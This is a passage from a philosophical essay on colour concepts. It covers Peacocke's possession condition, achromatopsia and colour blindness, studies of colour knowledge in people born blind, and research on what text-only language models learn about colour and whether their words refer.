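Defenders of Peacocke can reply that we report beliefs generously. We can truly say that Nordby believed the book to be red because he possessed the concept deferentially, but his failure to meet the condition shows that he did not possess it in full. But *Fully Understanding Concept Possession* (Verdejo 2018) argues that full understanding is not required to genuinely possess a concept. If so, a condition that only people with a full grasp can meet is not a condition for having the concept at all, and Nordby's failure to meet it shows what Alter would call a lack of mastery.

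Some philosophers would reject the terms of this debate. In a 2002 lecture, Fodor attacks the assumption that having a concept consists in knowing what an expression means or how to use it. If he is right, we could not use Peacocke's list of dispositions, or a longer one, to decide whether Nordby had the concept. Peacocke later shifted his emphasis. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book *Truly Understood* gives truth and reference a deeper role in explaining what it is to grasp a concept. Whether Nordby had the concept on this account depends on whether someone can know what it takes for a thing to be red without ever having seen red, which was the original question.

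The case for a shared concept is strongest where Nordby and his friends agree and disagree about things. But it doesn't explain why Nordby, if he shared the concept and knew the science, couldn't apply "red" by eye. Peacocke's condition does explain this, and it identifies exactly what he couldn't do, which was make the judgments that people make from how things look.

### Black, white and grey

Peacocke's condition may also imply that Nordby lacks concepts that nobody thought he lacked. Nordby writes that he sees only the shades that "colour-normals describe as" black, white and grey. As a first approximation, he compares his world to a sharp black-and-white film. Mandik (2014), in *What Is Visual and Phenomenal but Concerns Neither Hue Nor Shade?*, sets out this comparison as an argument. Seeing with rods alone is like normal night vision, which is like looking at black-and-white pictures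 by day, so seeing with rods alone must be like looking at such pictures. Mandik draws on Akins (2014), in *Black and white and colour*, to challenge both premises.

If the challenge succeeds, the shades that Nordby saw may have been quite unlike the greys that other people see. On this theory, he would then lack the ordinary concepts of black, white and grey as well as red. Yet he could talk to photographers about contrast and match colours to a printed grey scale, and other people with complete achromatopsia made practically the same matches. It would be very odd to say that he didn't know what grey was. Whether he knew would also depend on a disputed fact about his experience that might make no difference to anything he said or did.

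### People who are partly colour-blind

Total colour blindness is rare, so one might put up with odd results about Nordby. But about 8 per cent of men in European populations have some form of colour blindness, according to Allen, Quinlan and colleagues (2021), in *What is it like to be colour-blind?*. Most of them have three types of cone, one of which responds abnormally. About one man in fifty is a red-green dichromat, who has only two types of cone. Textbooks usually say that dichromats see only yellows, blues and greys. Allen and colleagues lay out the rival views, and Peacocke's condition gives a different result on each:

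| View | What a red-green dichromat sees | Does he have the ordinary concept *red*? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard view | Yellows, blues and greys | No, though he has *yellow* and *blue* |
| Alien colour view | Colours that people with normal vision never see | No, and he has no other ordinary colour concept either |
| Revised reduction view | Pure yellow and blue as others see them, and a plain yellowishness or bluishness where others see orange or purple | No, though he has *yellow* and *blue* |
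| Common colour view | Reds and greens as well, at least in good conditions | Yes, if his experience of red is similar enough |

In *What do the colour-blind see?*, Broackes (2009) defends a version of the common colour view. Allen and colleagues mention that he is partly colour-blind himself. He starts with the chemist John Dalton, who was probably a dichromat and confused reds, greens and browns, but didn't describe them as all looking alike. Green woollen cloth looked a dull brownish red to him, while ale looked green. Broackes also describes an experiment by Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich in which three dichromats arranged fifteen small coloured caps in order of similarity. Two of them produced the muddled order typical of their condition, but then named the caps' colours as accurately as people with normal vision.

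Jameson and Hurvich concluded that the two men were inferring the names from lightness, by a rule such as "if dark, then red". If so, the men were doing what Nordby did with dark glass, and Peacocke's condition excludes them. Broackes replies that one cap should have misled anyone who followed this rule, yet both men named it correctly. This is good evidence against the rule, though they might have followed a subtler one. Broackes adds that dichromats often do better with large, well-lit surfaces and more time to look. He suggests that they gather information by moving their eyes and seeing a thing in different lights until it comes to look red to them. Nordby also gathered information from changing light, when the vowels on the cards turned grey, but he reports only a change of shade and then an inference, not a new kind of appearance.

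If Broackes is right, Dalton had experiences of red and was disposed to call things red because of them, so he could have the ordinary concept even though he misapplied it to green tablecloths. Nordby with a perfect meter would never misapply the word, yet he would lack the concept. Peacocke can accept this, since someone can have a concept without using it accurately. A novice bird-watcher may have the concept of a hawk and call every buzzard one. It is harder to accept that we can't tell whether one man in fifty has the concept of red until vision scientists settle what he sees. In ordinary life we would say that a man who calls most red things red, and accepts correction about the others, knows what red is.

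### Whether the condition is circular

Peacocke's condition mentions experiences in which things look red. If a thinker had to recognise her experience as one of something looking red, she would need the concept of red before she could meet the condition for having it. Peacocke avoids this by describing the experience with a technical term, red′ ("red prime"), which stands for the quality that a region of a person's visual field has when she sees something red in normal conditions. The thinker can meet the condition without knowing this term, just as a cyclist can lean at the angle a bend requires without knowing what an angle is.

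Michael Smith's *Peacocke on red and red′* (1986) responds to an earlier statement of the view. Peacocke had tried twice to show that we could define red by means of red′ even if nobody could have the concept of red′ without already having the concept of red. Smith argues that both attempts fail. We can use red′ to describe the role that the concept of red plays in a person's thinking, but that falls short of Peacocke's own standard for a definition. Smith suggests that we might do better to give up defining concepts of this kind, as Colin McGinn and others have urged.

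This objection matters less to Nordby's case than it might seem to. A definition has to avoid circularity if it is meant to explain red to someone who has no idea of it, but a requirement only has to be true for us to use it to judge whether Nordby met it. Nordby could have read Peacocke's condition, understood red′ as a name for something that happens in other people's vision, and correctly concluded that he didn't meet the condition, though this would not have brought him any closer to meeting it.

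The circle is more serious if concepts help to make experiences what they are. Mandik, for example, holds that the difference between consciously seeing red and consciously seeing blue is the difference between using the concept of red and using the concept of blue. The experience then can't explain how a thinker gets the concept, because she needs the concept to have the experience. Mandik also holds that anyone who has the concepts used in an experience can grasp what that experience is like. If so, and if Nordby learned the ordinary concept of red through language, he should have been able to grasp what seeing red is like, but he says he could not. A philosopher who shares Mandik's view must either disbelieve Nordby or say that the concept he learned from other people's talk is not the one that people with colour vision use when they see red.

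## What people born blind know about colour

In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke tells of a studious blind man who had struggled, with the help of books and friends, to understand the names of light and colours. One day the man boasted that he now knew what "scarlet" meant. When a friend asked what it was, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

Locke thought that no amount of explanation would have helped. He also thought a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but take the word to refer to their texture, as Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University who has run many of the experiments below, explains in a National Eye Institute release (2021) that, on Locke's view, a blind person could learn the arbitrary fact that marigolds are yellow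 but would miss any deeper understanding of colour. Nordby said something similar about himself, but he could see light and dark. Most people born blind can't, so they provide a stricter test.

Early educational psychologists agreed with Locke. They called blind people's colour words "verbalisms" because they thought the words were meaningless when blind people used them. Bedny (2019) contrasts this view with Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's 1985 report on Kelly, a blind four-year-old. When someone told Kelly to look, she held out her hands. When someone asked her to stop her mother seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. She also understood that colours were physical properties that sighted people could perceive and she could not. A child who understands this won't think "yellow" names a texture, because she can feel textures.

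### Single facts and the reasons behind them

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, tested Locke's prediction on 20 adults blind from birth and 19 sighted adults. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes the three experiments. In the first, participants gave a common colour for each of 54 objects, which included natural things such as strawberries, man-made things whose colour serves a purpose, such as stop signs, and man-made things whose colour doesn't, such as books. Only half of the blind participants said bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones.

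Participants also judged how likely it was that two objects of the same kind would have the same colour. Both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, but thought this less likely for two books. A blind person might have picked up some of this from hearing people talk about strawberries, so the second experiment used invented objects. Participants imagined landing on a remote island with an unknown civilisation. They might learn, for instance, that a green gem called an "Enly" was a source of power there, and then judge how likely the next Enly was to be green. The two groups again made similar judgments.

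In the third experiment, participants explained why things have the colours they do. For natural objects, about a third of each group said the objects are just that way, and a similar number described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter cited visibility. The groups differed more over objects whose colour serves no purpose, where 64 per cent of one group and 44 per cent of the other cited aesthetic choice.

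A person born blind can be wrong about an animal's colour and still reason well about it. Sighted people say that polar bears are white so that they blend in with the snow. In *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, Rosen reports that quite a few blind participants said polar bears are black so that they absorb heat. They were wrong, but they knew that dark things warm up in the sun and that an animal's colour can help it survive. This is nearly the reverse of what Locke expected, which was that blind people would learn the facts about colour without understanding them.

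The same laboratory has since looked more closely at how blind people reach such judgments. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 congenitally blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. In each pair, bright colours help one object serve its purpose but are useless or distracting on the other.

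Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, by about the same margin. Other sighted people had rated how useful many colours would be to each object. Their ratings predicted the two groups' answers almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.84 for the sighted and 0.82 for the blind, where 1 is a perfect match in order. The two groups gave different reasons. A sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are usually for children and that colours grab a child's attention. Sighted participants also agreed with each other more than blind participants agreed with them, presumably because the sighted could remember real books and candies as well as think about what the makers wanted.

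### Colours that nobody can work out

People can't work out that flamingos are pink by reasoning about purposes. In their 2019 study, Kim and colleagues gave 20 blind and 20 sighted participants cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The study tested whether blind people learn about appearances mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them. If they do, the two groups should agree most about whatever sighted people find easiest to describe. To measure ease of description, the researchers scored the words that sighted participants used for their own piles, giving higher scores when people used fewer words and agreed on them.

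| Sorting by | How easily sighted people put it into words | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Colour was by far the easiest feature to describe and the one on which the groups agreed least. The sighted participants consistently sorted the animals into piles such as white (polar bear, sheep, swan) and pink (pig, flamingo). The blind participants made no such piles, and they disagreed with each other nearly as much as with the sighted. Their colour piles followed biological relatedness a little, while those of the sighted didn't follow it at all. Apparently some blind participants guessed that related animals would share a colour. That strategy works well for shape and texture, since anyone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but it fails for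 colour, since panthers are black and lions, their close relatives, are yellow.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what animals look like from what kind of animal they are. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied in the same journal, and the title of their reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, suggests another reason for the result. People rarely mention some colours that are easy to describe, such as the black of a crow, and Hauptman and colleagues note that uncommon colours, such as the green of a banana, get named more often than typical ones. If so, the blind participants were often like a sighted person who has never seen an aardvark or been told about one. We can learn very little about anyone's concept of grey from this kind of ignorance about animals.

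In 2007 Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar everyday things were. Overall the two groups' judgments were very close, with a correlation above 0.88. But when people compared fruits and vegetables three at a time, the blind participants were less likely to go by colour, according to The American Scholar. Most of them could name the colours accurately, so this difference is harder to put down to ignorance. Kim and colleagues note that it remained even for blind people who knew, for example, that bananas are yellow.

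So these participants knew the colours but didn't mention them unless asked. One explanation is that a blind person experiences a lemon as sour, waxy and sharp-smelling, whereas a sighted person notices the yellow first. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) similarly found that blind people listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted people did, although the two groups shared a great deal of knowledge.

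### How colours relate to one another

The tasks so far concern which colours things have, and a person could do well on them while knowing nothing about how red differs from green. But blind adults also know how colours are related. They know that red and orange are alike and that both are unlike blue and green. However, *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026) describes earlier work in which blind people categorised colours much less uniformly than sighted people. The differences among the blind people seemed to follow how much experience they had with colour words.

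In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, Bedny and Kim (2020) asked 20 blind and 15 sighted adults to rate how natural colour comparisons sounded. Both groups found it most natural to say that one red mug is redder than another, less natural to say that it is redder than a purple mug, and least natural to say that it is redder than a blue one. To rank the sentences this way, a person has to know that red comes in degrees and that purple is closer to it than blue is. The similarity of the colours affected sighted people's ratings more than blind people's.

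Locke's blind man thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Spence and Di Stefano (2026), in *Aligning sensations*, ask why so many writers have paired the two. This is by far the most common pairing of an instrument with a colour. The painter Kandinsky made it, and Oscar Wilde compared Salome's lips to a scarlet blast of trumpets. In 1876 a speaker at the Musical Association in Britain proposed printing the brass and drum parts in red, because musicians agreed so strongly about the colours of instruments. Spence and Di Stefano trace the pairing back to Locke, so some later writers may have inherited it. They also consider two explanations that would apply to people who had never read him, that red and the trumpet are both arousing and that a trumpet may remind people of soldiers on parade in scarlet uniforms.

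Locke's blind man, who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet, had heard trumpets and could have heard people talk about soldiers' coats. His answer may therefore have been quite a good one, given what he knew. His mistake, if he made one, was to offer a resemblance as an account of what scarlet is. A musician who calls the trumpet scarlet doesn't make that mistake, because he has seen scarlet things.

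Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, tested whether blind people share another of these odd pairings. They asked 46 people who had lost their sight before the age of three and had no memory of colours, and 46 sighted people of similar age and education, whether red or yellow was heavier. The published statistics imply that 42 of the sighted participants and 31 of the blind ones chose red, compared with about 23 expected in each group from guessing. The blind participants must have got the association from language, or at least from something other than seeing colours. Since it was weaker in them, seeing colours probably strengthens it.

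Red-green colour blindness allows a similar comparison with people who see some colours. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021) asked 64 colour-blind men and 66 men with normal vision to match 12 colours with 20 emotions. Some men read the colours' names and the rest saw patches. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.82 for names and 0.80 for patches, and the severity of a man's colour blindness made no difference. Answers for names and patches were somewhat more consistent with each other among the men with normal vision. A colour-blind man who saw a patch may have worked out its name first and then matched emotions to the name.

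Jonauskaite and colleagues also review earlier studies in which colour-blind people arranged colours by similarity. The contrast between red and green was lost when they arranged colour patches but preserved when they arranged colour words, along with the contrasts between blue and yellow and between dark and light. So they knew more about how red and green are related than they could see. On the standard view of what colour-blind people see, they must have learned the rest from other people.

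### Two forms of colour knowledge

Sighted people also learn about colours from others, and they may store what they have heard separately from what they have seen. Wang, Men and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, used brain imaging to compare sighted people with people blind from birth or early childhood. A region near the front of the left temporal lobe supported knowledge of objects' colours in both groups, while other regions did so only in the sighted. Lu, Wang and Bi (2023), in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*, place the visual form of this knowledge in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. Bi (2021), in *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain*, proposes more generally that people store such knowledge in two codes, one from the senses and one from language.

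The language-based form has content beyond the words themselves. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* (Striem-Amit and colleagues, 2018) compares words like "rainbow" and "freedom". People born blind can't perceive either, but their brains responded differently to "rainbow", which names an object. Colour may be a special case, however. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2025) reports no large differences between blind and sighted people anywhere in the cortex for the names of animals and verbs such as "sparkle" and "flash". Some earlier researchers had found that colour words, unlike these, produce responses in the visual areas of sighted people only, and Hauptman, Elli and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

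The two forms of colour knowledge are not independent. In a 2025 study, *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with the language system*, researchers tested 33 stroke patients and 35 healthy people on matching objects to their typical colours. According to Scimex's summary, people with stronger connections between language and visual regions had clearer colour knowledge in the visual region and did better on the task. However, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, found knowledge of objects' colours in monkeys, which have no developed language. Perhaps the visual form can arise without language, but humans come to rely on language to organise it.

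The experiments tested whether people know that roses are red. Mary knew that before she left her room, so this is a different kind of knowledge from the kind she is supposed to gain by leaving. A defender of Loar's reply might say that she leaves with the language-based form and then acquires the visual one, and that these are the textbook concept and the phenomenal concept of red. But two brain codes needn't amount to two concepts, just as a pianist who knows a tune both by its notes and in her fingers doesn't know two tunes.

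### Whether it is the same concept

The experiments refute Locke's prediction if understanding colour means being able to explain why things have their colours and predict the colours of new things. They don't settle whether blind people have the concept that sighted people express with "red", because the main theories of that concept are compatible with all these results.

Peacocke's condition for having the concept red requires a thinker to be disposed to judge that a thing is red because of how it looks. The researchers gave blind participants their tasks in spoken words or Braille, so they could test only judgments about things the participants weren't looking at. Even if every blind participant had answered perfectly, Peacocke could have said that they knew all about red under a different concept. On Ball's view, the participants have the ordinary concept because they share a language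 with people who see colours. They would still have it if half of them got the colour of bananas wrong, just as the man who thought he had arthritis in his thigh still had the concept of arthritis.

Understanding colour in general is also different from understanding red. Suppose someone tells you that everything has a property called tave, which only bats can detect. Plants and animals get their tave from their biology, and manufacturers choose the tave of what they make, sometimes so that bats will recognise it. You would expect two strawberries to have the same tave and two books to differ, and you could give sensible reasons. You would do well in the island experiment without being able to tell one tave from another.

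The experiments on "redder" and on red and yellow go further because they involve particular colours, but they too show knowledge of relations, namely that red is closer to purple than to blue and heavier than yellow. Someone can learn from a family tree how forty people are related without having met any of them. A philosopher who thinks a concept is nothing more than a place in a network of such relations will say that the blind participants have the concept of red, with a few gaps. One who thinks the network must be connected to experience at some point will say that they have only a very detailed description.

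In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate how much people experience the things named by 100 nouns, such as "peacock" and "velvet", through sight, touch and the other senses. The researchers asked about "people" instead of "you" because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise answer 0 for sight every time. On a scale from 0 to 5, the blind participants gave sight an average of 4.09 and the sighted participants gave it 4.36, a difference that could be due to chance. The blind participants gave touch higher ratings than the sighted did. In their ratings for sight, the blind participants were reporting other people's experience, and doing so very accurately.

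The differences between the groups also don't settle whether people born blind possess colour concepts, because someone can possess a concept and seldom use it. The blind participants in the 2007 study left colour out when they compared fruit, but so does a sighted cook who groups fruit by sweetness.

Alfonso Caramazza, a Harvard psychologist who worked on some of the brain studies, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red the way the rest of us learn about quarks, or about justice and virtue, through words. This fits the evidence about how they learn, but the comparison with quarks is less apt for the concept itself. A blind person who says that a rose is red relies on people who have seen red roses, while a physicist can't rely on people who have seen quarks, because nobody has. Justice and virtue are less straightforward examples than Caramazza suggests, because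 a sentimentalist would deny that anyone learns those concepts from words alone.

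## What language models trained only on text know about colour

People born blind learn about colours from what others say, but they can also feel the sun heat dark cloth and ask a friend what somebody is wearing. A language model trained only on text has just the text. It learns to predict words from the words around them, and in doing so builds a long list of numbers to represent each word. If those numbers place red nearer to orange than to blue, the arrangement must have come from what people wrote, and nearly all of those people could see.

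### How text carries the order of the colours

Words with related meanings tend to occur near the same other words. Suppose we count how often three colour words occur near "fire", "sunset" and "sea" in a pile of novels. With invented counts, red might score 8, 6 and 1, orange 6, 7 and 1, and blue 1, 2 and 9. If we treat each set of three numbers as a position in space, red is √(2² + 1² + 0²) ≈ 2.2 from orange and √(7² + 4² + 8²) ≈ 11.4 from blue, even if none of the novels says that red resembles orange.

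We then need the distances between the colours as people see them. Researchers often use CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly tracks how different they look. For the standard red, orange and blue of web pages, the comparison comes out like this:

| Pair | Distance in the invented counts | Distance in CIELAB |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2.2 | 61 |
| Red and blue | 11.4 | 176 |
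| Orange and blue | 10.7 | 199 |

The two columns use different units, so we compare only their order. Red and orange are the closest pair in both, but the pair furthest apart differs between them. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total number of comparisons. Here it is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order throughout and 0 no relation. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers for each word and learn them by prediction, but researchers can compare the distances in the same way.

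### Early studies

Word statistics predict the colour associations of blind people, as van Paridon and Lupyan found in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*. They reanalysed a study in which 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people rated nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe, and added 130 more sighted people. They trained a simple program that represents words as numbers on American fiction and measured, for instance, whether its numbers for "blue" were closer to those for "cold" or "hot". These measurements predicted both groups' ratings, with a standardised effect of 0.40 for the sighted and 0.33 for the blind.

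The program seems to have learned to associate blue with cold because both words appear near words like "ice". Phrases like "red hot" seem to matter little, since the predictions hardly changed when van Paridon and Lupyan deleted every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales. The predictions became much worse when the researchers deleted sentences containing words that people had named as links, such as "ice" for blue and cold. This removed 31 per cent of the text, but the loss of text can't be the whole explanation, because a different filter removed 80 per cent and did less damage.

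Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared three early language models' representations of colour words with the words' positions in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates perceived difference. They put 18 common colour words into sentences of the form "the skirt is red", and placed each word in CIELAB by averaging the colour samples that people had given that name. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between distances in the representations and distances in CIELAB reached 0.24 for BERT, one of the three models, and 0.17 at best for simple statistics about neighbouring words. They also fitted a formula that converts a word's representation into a position in CIELAB, and tested it on colours they had left out of the fitting. BERT scored 0.76 and the simple statistics 0.72, where 0 would mean that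 the formula did no better than when the colours were shuffled.

The gap between 0.24 and 0.76 arises because tau compares a word's whole representation with colour space, while the formula only needs information about colour to be present somewhere among the numbers. The whole representation of "red" also reflects many associations unrelated to how red looks. Abdou and colleagues found that colour words common in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well.

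Researchers could question later models directly. For *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 14 colours. They gave each colour as a hex code, a six-character code specifying how much red, green and blue light to mix. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, and a map drawn from GPT-4's ratings reproduced the colour wheel. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and when questioned in Russian, GPT-4 divided the blues between them roughly as Russian speakers did.

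Hex codes give the models some help, since similar codes usually stand for similar colours. However, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* reports that distances based on the amounts of red, green and blue light correlate with human judgments at only 0.60. The paper also introduces a much harder test than correlation. It removes the names from two arrangements of colours, pairs the points in whatever way best preserves the distances, and checks how many colours are paired with themselves. Between people with normal colour vision and GPT-4, 91.4 per cent of colours were matched this way. The figure was 11.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 4.3 per cent for CIELAB, although CIELAB's distances correlated with human judgments at 0.71. So CIELAB is only a rough guide to how people judge colours, and a model can depart from it without departing from human judgments.

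### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Newer text-only models still match CIELAB only weakly. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested five of them, and one model that also takes images, on thousands of colour descriptions in up to ten languages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the match with CIELAB ranged from 0 to 0.2. It peaked in the early and middle stages of processing and fell sharply towards the end, where the model predicts the next word. Descriptions in different languages matched one another better, at 0.15 to 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that these models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared across languages, rather than a geometry of colour perception.

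That conclusion is fair for the representations as a whole, though some of the descriptions were phrases like "olive oil", which mean much more than a colour. Classifiers trained on the best-matching stages also sorted colours correctly 96.7 per cent of the time. As with BERT, the representations contain information about colour, but it doesn't determine their overall arrangement.

People learn about more than colour through their senses. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with thousands of people on ratings of about 4,442 words. Some ratings concerned emotion or abstractness, and others the senses or movement, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images.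 For each kind of rating, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings matched individual people's as closely as people's ratings matched one another's. The models passed 16 of 28 comparisons on emotion, abstractness and similar features, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six passes on the senses and movement, so the text-only models had none.

The text-only models did poorly, but this may partly reflect difficulty with the rating task. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the human ratings can substantially improve a model's other ratings. Perhaps the models had already learned much of what they needed from text and were bad at turning it into numbers. But the extra training also supplied new information from people with senses, so the improvement doesn't settle how much the models had learned from text.

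Researchers can use colour metaphors, such as "green with envy", to compare language models with colour-blind people. *Statistical or Embodied?* (Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2025) surveyed adults with normal colour vision, colour-blind adults, painters and ChatGPT. The colour-blind adults and those with normal vision chose very similar colours for abstract and made-up words. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, also had strong associations, but they often differed from people's. It linked "math" to blue more strongly than people did, and the made-up word "gricker" overwhelmingly to green. According to USC Chan, it failed more often on new metaphors, such as "the meeting made him burgundy", and when asked for the opposite of green.

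The researchers take this to show that even limited experience of colour helps people grasp what colours mean. The evidence is thin, because a colour-blind adult differs from GPT-3.5 in far more than having seen some colours. People born blind would be a better comparison, since they differ from the other participants mainly in lacking sight. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by the time the study came out, and its failure on "burgundy" may reflect the model's limits more than the limits of learning from text.

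### What training on images changed

The evidence on image training is mixed. In preliminary tests, Abdou and colleagues found no major difference between text-only models and early models also trained on images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat the average of the older models by 0.15 on colour, but also by 0.16 on musical pitch. Images should help with colour but not pitch, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to richer training on text.

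Xu and colleagues found a more specific benefit in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of their study. The correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings of how much people experience things by sight rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. Across the 18 kinds of rating, the correlation generally rose most for those most closely related to sight. The two findings are compatible, since a model can learn from text that red is close to orange and still be bad at judging how visual a peacock is. But OpenAI has published little about how GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5, so neither study can isolate the effect of images or show how much they contributed to GPT-4's 91.4 per cent on the matching test.

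Training on images also doesn't guarantee human-like colour naming. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) used a 100-word vocabulary to test 162 models that link images to text, and found that the models persistently differed from people's shared memory of the colours. More data alone was not enough to fix this, but careful data selection mattered a good deal.

### Whether thinking requires senses

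Some philosophers and computer scientists think that all these comparisons are irrelevant, because a system without senses can't think about anything. The underlying worry is that the symbol "red" means something only if it is connected to seeing red. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this worry in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out the resulting argument that language models don't think, because thinking requires senses and they have none.

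Chalmers rejects the premise that thinking requires senses. He asks us to conceive of a "pure thinker", a being that has never sensed or even imagined anything but can judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. He finds nothing incoherent in this, and argues that we should accept such a being as possible unless we discover that thought depends on the senses. The usual arguments don't establish that it does. For instance, there is good evidence that *some* human concepts, such as red, depend on sensory representation, but little evidence that the concept *two* does.

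Chalmers's argument doesn't show that text-only models have the full concept of red. He holds that a pure thinker could have the concept only as Mary does in her room, with an incomplete understanding that relies on other people's use of the word or on mathematical structure. A pure thinker that could also converse could think about Barack Obama and about water, but still wouldn't fully master *red*. So someone could accept everything Chalmers says about thought in general and still agree with Harnad about colour.

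A separate objection is that distances between colours do not establish reference, the link between a word and what it stands for. Three towns that lie 61, 176 and 199 kilometres apart form the same triangle as red, orange and blue in CIELAB, so the distances alone don't show that they are distances between colours. The arrangement of a large number of colours is far more distinctive, which is why the matching test could pair up most of GPT-4's colours without their names. But the researchers had already chosen to match them to human colour judgments. Likewise, Abdou and colleagues supplied the link between words and colours themselves when they fitted their formula to samples that people had named.

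Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words can get their reference from the people who wrote its training text. They imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. In fact Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only belief about Peano fits Gödel. The name Luke uses refers to Peano because its history leads back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would refer to nobody. The words in a model's training text have histories like that of the name Luke uses, and the model's own words can refer without the model knowing those histories.

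The answer then depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open. They suggest that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use a word as others do, and that it is unclear whether models have one. To show that isolation is no obstacle, they imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and learns to exchange messages through a screen. Most people would accept that when Izzy writes "Peano", he refers to Peano. But Izzy is human, so we may be assuming that he has the intention that models may lack. Mandelkern and Linzen note that Patrick Butlin, in a 2021 paper, accepts this kind of argument for chatbots but not for language models in general.

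A model's words may refer even if the model does not belong to a community. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), by Lederman and Mahowald, argues that generated text can have a derivative meaning because of its causal connection to the original writing. A photocopied page about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare in much the same way, although the photocopier does not have the concept of Shakespeare. Mandelkern and Linzen likewise claim only that a model's *words* may refer, and set aside whether the model itself does. If "red" in a model's output refers to red, its statements about tomatoes can be true, but this tells us very little about whether the model has the concept of red.

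### What a matching structure shows about the concept

Studies of text-only models show that a program can learn a good deal about how colours are related from writing alone. They don't show whether it also learns where each colour word stops applying. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) points out that human colour categories are graded, overlapping and unequal in size, so two systems could agree on the distances between colours but draw the boundaries differently. Something similar happened in the English naming task, where GPT-4 most often chose "turquoise" for 46 colour samples and people did so for only 15.

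If a concept is only a place in a network of relations, a closer match brings a text-only model closer to having the concept of red. On Ball's view the match matters much less, because someone who defers to other speakers can have a concept they grasp poorly, as the man with arthritis does. It is unclear whether a model that changes its answer when corrected is deferring in this sense. That may depend on the intention that Mandelkern and Linzen were unsure about.

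Peacocke's condition concerns judging colours by how things look, so no match between structures could satisfy it. A text-only model that receives the code for pure red and answers "red" resembles the woman with the colour meter, because other people decided what the code stands for. However, Chalmers is tentatively inclined to think that a model which processes images well enough when they are written out as text might count as sensing them. If he is right, reading colour codes could be a very simple form of sensing, and a model that learned "red" from enough of them might meet a condition of the same form as Peacocke's, as the wearer of the antenna did. It would then have a colour concept of its own, though not the one that sighted people express with "red".

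## A scientist who has never felt fear

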